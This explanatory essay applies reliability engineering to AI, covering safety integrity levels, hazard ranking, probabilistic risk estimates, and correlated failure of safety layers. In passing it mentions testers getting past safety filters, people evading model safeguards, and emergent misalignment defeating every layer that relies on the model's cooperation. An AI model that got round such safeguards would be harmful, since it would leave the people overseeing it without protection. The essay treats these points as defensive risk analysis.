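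The committee's criticism of training methods is stronger. Training normally minimises the average error, so it can favour a model that does slightly better in common conditions and much worse in rare ones, such as fog if it makes up only 1% of driving.

| | Errors in clear weather | Errors in fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% |
| Model B | 0.3% | 1% | 0.307% |

Model A has the lower average but performs poorly in fog. The committee proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each. The developers then collect enough training data to meet the targets, and a separate team collects its own data to check that the model meets them. This gives engineers something closer to a specification. The committee calls the approach promising but presents it as one of several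 that researchers are still exploring. It should work best for systems in fairly predictable surroundings, such as warehouse robots.

### A failure budget for a trained model

Hardware failure rates do not reveal design flaws, so Khlaaf recommends building instead on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, which starts from hazards to people rather than defects in parts. An assessor estimates each hazard's severity and probability, then ranks the hazards by the product of the two. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose answers are biased against certain groups. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "occasional" in probability, which means between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

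The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom. Khlaaf's method needs such probabilities for AI, which are hard to obtain, and Khlaaf leaves the question of how to find them to future research. Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques such as fault trees also goes too far, because an analyst can put a design flaw or a gap in the training data into a fault tree as easily as a worn bearing. The difficulty is in giving that event a probability and recognising which other events share its cause.

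Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think engineers can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to an AI system. They argue that the required SIL doesn't depend on what is inside the controller. If a wrong output could injure someone, the function needs the same SIL whether a relay, a program or a neural network produces the output. They regard a trained model as a statistical model, like a line fitted to points on a graph but much more complicated. In their view, engineers can estimate the probability that such a model will be wrong and reserve part of the permitted rate of random failures for its errors.

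They attach several conditions to this:

- The type of model must suit the problem, because no amount of data will make a straight line fit a curve.
- The training data must be representative of the conditions in use, and every copy must operate in a similar environment.
- The engineer must be able to detect outliers, including kinds of input that never occurred in training.
- The measure of error must reflect how much each mistake matters.
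- The model must either classify all its training data correctly or have an error probability that the engineer can calculate well.

Braband and Schäbe illustrate the risks with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All the usual statistics agree to at least two decimal places, so an engineer who saw only the statistics could not tell the sets apart. Yet one set follows a curve, another contains an outlier, and in a third a single distant point determines the slope of the fitted line.

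Meeting the last condition provides less assurance than it seems to. The National Academies' committee notes that a network that makes no errors on its training data may still make errors on new images.

### How the budget works

Braband and Schäbe's worked example has a single input. In a similar hypothetical case, a safety function must stop a machine when a bearing is worn, and the model's only input is the loudness of the bearing's hum. Worn bearings average 60 decibels and unworn ones 46, both with a standard deviation of 4. The model classifies a bearing as worn if its hum is louder than a threshold, so a dangerous error occurs when a worn bearing is quieter than the threshold.

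A SIL 1 function must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the model, and divide the model's half again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

α is the probability of a dangerous error. The engineer calculates it from deliberately pessimistic values for the average and the spread, because the true values are unknown and the model has to learn them from a sample. γ is the probability that one of those values was not pessimistic enough, and it counts twice because there are two of them. The smaller the sample, the more pessimistic the values have to be, and the lower the engineer must set the threshold.

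| Worn bearings in the sample | Threshold | False alarms on sound bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread known exactly | 52.2 dB | 6% |
| 100 | 49.8 dB | 17% |
| 20 | 45.7 dB | 53% |

With a sample of only 20 bearings, the model meets its safety budget but raises an alarm for more than half of the sound bearings. An advantage of this method is that uncertainty about the model makes the model less useful rather than less safe.

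The method becomes much less convincing at higher SILs. A SIL 4 function must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If the engineer divides this limit in the same proportions, α is 0.000025, and the threshold must be more than four standard deviations below the average for worn bearings. A sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no reading that low, so the result depends entirely on the assumption that loudness follows the normal curve. If one worn bearing in 1,000 hums quietly because it has a different grease, the model will miss worn bearings at least 40 times as often as calculated, and a second copy of the model would miss the same ones.

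Braband and Schäbe call their example academic and say that even this very simple case required complicated mathematics. In 2020, they knew of no complete published safety argument for any application of AI. They considered relying on a record of use instead, but the scheme they cite requires 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. They ended by asking other researchers which checkable assumptions would justify a safety claim for a model that separates points already sorted into two classes. The points in their problem have only two dimensions, whereas a camera image has many thousands.

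The two positions can be reconciled. For a narrow task with a stable operational profile, testers can measure how often a model is wrong, so Braband and Schäbe are right that its errors belong in the calculation. But engineers cannot tell from that rate which flaw caused the errors or how many other systems share it, so they also need the kind of analysis that Khlaaf recommends.

### Estimates for general-purpose AI

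No one can list all the tasks a general-purpose model might perform, and its worst possible effects have never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore replace the component failure rates of a conventional probabilistic risk assessment with structured estimates. Their assessors work through a list of the system's characteristics in four categories: capabilities, knowledge of dangerous subjects, access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect.

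For each item, the assessors imagine that this one characteristic is as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stay the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from the system's competence as well as from its mistakes. They write each scenario as a chain of steps from the system to the injured people, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, they rate the harm on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk level between 0 and 9.

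The likelihood comes from multiplying along the chain:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

If these probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, their product is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not assume independence, but assessors have to notice the dependence themselves. For example, people who get round a model's safeguards may be more skilled than average, and therefore more likely to do harm with what they obtain.

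Some of the numbers can come from tests. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use this rate as evidence for that step, after allowing for differences between the test and real use. Other evidence includes trends in capabilities, records from similar systems and theoretical arguments. For many steps, however, the main source is expert judgement. Team members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasons where they disagree and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified.

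Each band on the likelihood scale spans at least a factor of ten. If the assessors can only place the probability of each of three steps within such a band, the product of the three may be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The summary shows the highest risk level in each category, not the total. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is about one in 100, but the summary would show the level for one in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that an average would not hide the worst scenario, and a separate table lists all the scenarios.

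They defend rough estimates by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that two teams may reach different figures and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to check. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the method, but the workbook that implements it was still an early version in its first user tests. For now, the method's main benefit is that it makes assessors write down their assumptions so that others can dispute them. Its figures are less well supported than failure rates counted from observed failures.

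### Old tools with new measurements

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose keeping most of the classical methods but changing what engineers measure with them. The table lists some of their changes beside the equivalents for ordinary hardware.

| | Hardware | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Operating hours | Miles, hours of work on tasks, or calls to software tools |
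| Stress in an accelerated test | Heat or vibration | Altered queries, injected errors or hostile inputs |
| Repair | A new part | Retraining, a new policy or tighter permissions |
| When old evidence lapses | After a change of design | After a change to the model, its documents or its tools |

Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They do not give failure rates for incidents when nobody recorded how much the systems were used, which avoids treating a collection of news reports as a rate. They also look for failures that occur between components. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed.

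Some classical reliability tools are much less useful for AI systems. When engineers heat an electronic component to make it fail sooner, they can often use a known relation between temperature and decay to calculate its life at normal temperature. They have no comparable law for converting an AI system's failure rate on hostile prompts into its failure rate in ordinary use. Accelerated tests of an AI system can therefore find faults, but they can't predict how often those faults will cause failures in ordinary use.

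The definition of failure is also harder to apply. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and they count a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person. Both rules make sense for a medical adviser, but the first requires someone to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and the second would give a perfect record to a system that refers every question to a person. As with the anti-missile program that does nothing, the specification has to state how often the system must act.

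Their review's position on redundancy is consistent with the measured correlations between models. It cites recent experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, and warns against multiplying the agents' reliabilities. The review proposes a programme and includes three case studies, but it does not test the whole programme.

### Layers of protection

Developers of general-purpose models often rely on several imperfect safety measures at once. They may filter the model's answers, monitor how people use it, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. If three such measures each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time.

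Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment techniques can give this kind of protection. They compared seven representative techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing, to see how much the techniques' failure modes overlap. They used the comparison to discuss which research to prioritize. They reason that a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest may be worth more than an improved version of one developers already use.

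As with other common causes, even a small overlap has a large effect. If each of the three layers still fails 10% of the time, but 1% of the time a single condition causes all three to fail, they fail together about 1.07% of the time, nearly eleven times the rate for independent layers. A change in the model's character during training, like the one behind emergent misalignment, might cause every layer that depends on the model's cooperation to fail at once.

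A developer can partly check this by testing the layers together instead of one at a time. About 3,000 attempts without a joint failure would support the figure of 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

### What engineers can do now

Four precautions are available without any new theory. Each restores, at least in part, one of the assumptions that make failure records useful.

The operator can restrict the conditions of use so that they resemble those in which the failure rate was measured. In the earlier example of the camera and trained model, the plant could use the model only in clear daylight and rely on the old sensor at other times. The daylight failure rate would then apply. Car makers call such a set of permitted conditions an operational design domain, and Khlaaf proposes one for every AI system. It would state the application, the people involved, how the system could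 cause harm or be attacked, the groups at risk and the assets to protect. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Engineers have long used such restrictions, but they are harder to write for a chatbot than for a car, and a user can ignore them.

Monitoring helps restore the assumption of a constant failure rate. For an unchanged model, the rate varies only with the inputs, so the operator needs to know when the inputs change. The National Academies' committee recommends giving the system a detector for when it leaves its permitted conditions, and giving each learned component a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The system can then slow down, look again or hand over to something else.

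Such detectors also make errors, which matter more when they coincide with the model's failures. Suppose a model fails on one demand in 10,000 under permitted conditions and one in ten outside them, and 1% of demands fall outside them. Without a detector, the model fails on about 11 demands in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of the demands outside permitted conditions and passes them to a reliable backup reduces this to about 1.5, provided that its misses are unrelated to the model's failures. If it misses only cases in which the model also fails, the total is about 6. Such overlap is more likely when the detector and the model use the same camera, so a position signal or a thermometer may be a better monitor than a second learned component. The committee adds that developers can test a novelty detector only on kinds of novelty they already know about, and cannot check before release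 whether these are typical of what the system will encounter.

A simple safeguard that does not learn can restore independence, because it shares no training data with the model. Braband and Schäbe recommend that a conventional system with the full SIL check every dangerous decision and block it if necessary. The model then needs no SIL of its own. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the safeguard fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in ten million hours.

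This works only if a simple rule can recognise the danger. A simple rule can limit a robot's speed near people or the dose a pump delivers, but it cannot confirm that a road is clear. If the safeguard recognises only nine in ten dangerous commands, a dangerous command gets through about every 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often, and more reliable hardware would hardly help. An assessor should therefore check which dangers the rule covers before asking how reliable the hardware is.

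Staged release makes it somewhat more reasonable to assume that the list of failure modes is complete, because unknown faults can appear while few copies are in use. Suppose a company installs new software in 40 of its 4,000 cars for 30 days, and each car encounters the trigger for some unknown fault about once in 1,000 days. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 40 cars reveals the fault in that time. If the company had updated the whole fleet at once, it could have expected about four failures a day from the start.

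To keep this protection, the company has to repeat the stages for every new version. That conflicts with retraining a model whenever it encounters something new, which the National Academies' committee considers necessary for systems that operate in a changing world. A 30-day trial is also very unlikely to include a rare trigger that affects a whole city at once. If a type of power cut happens once in 20 years, the chance that it occurs during the trial is about 0.4%. The company would have to simulate the power cut or add a safeguard that works even if the model fails.
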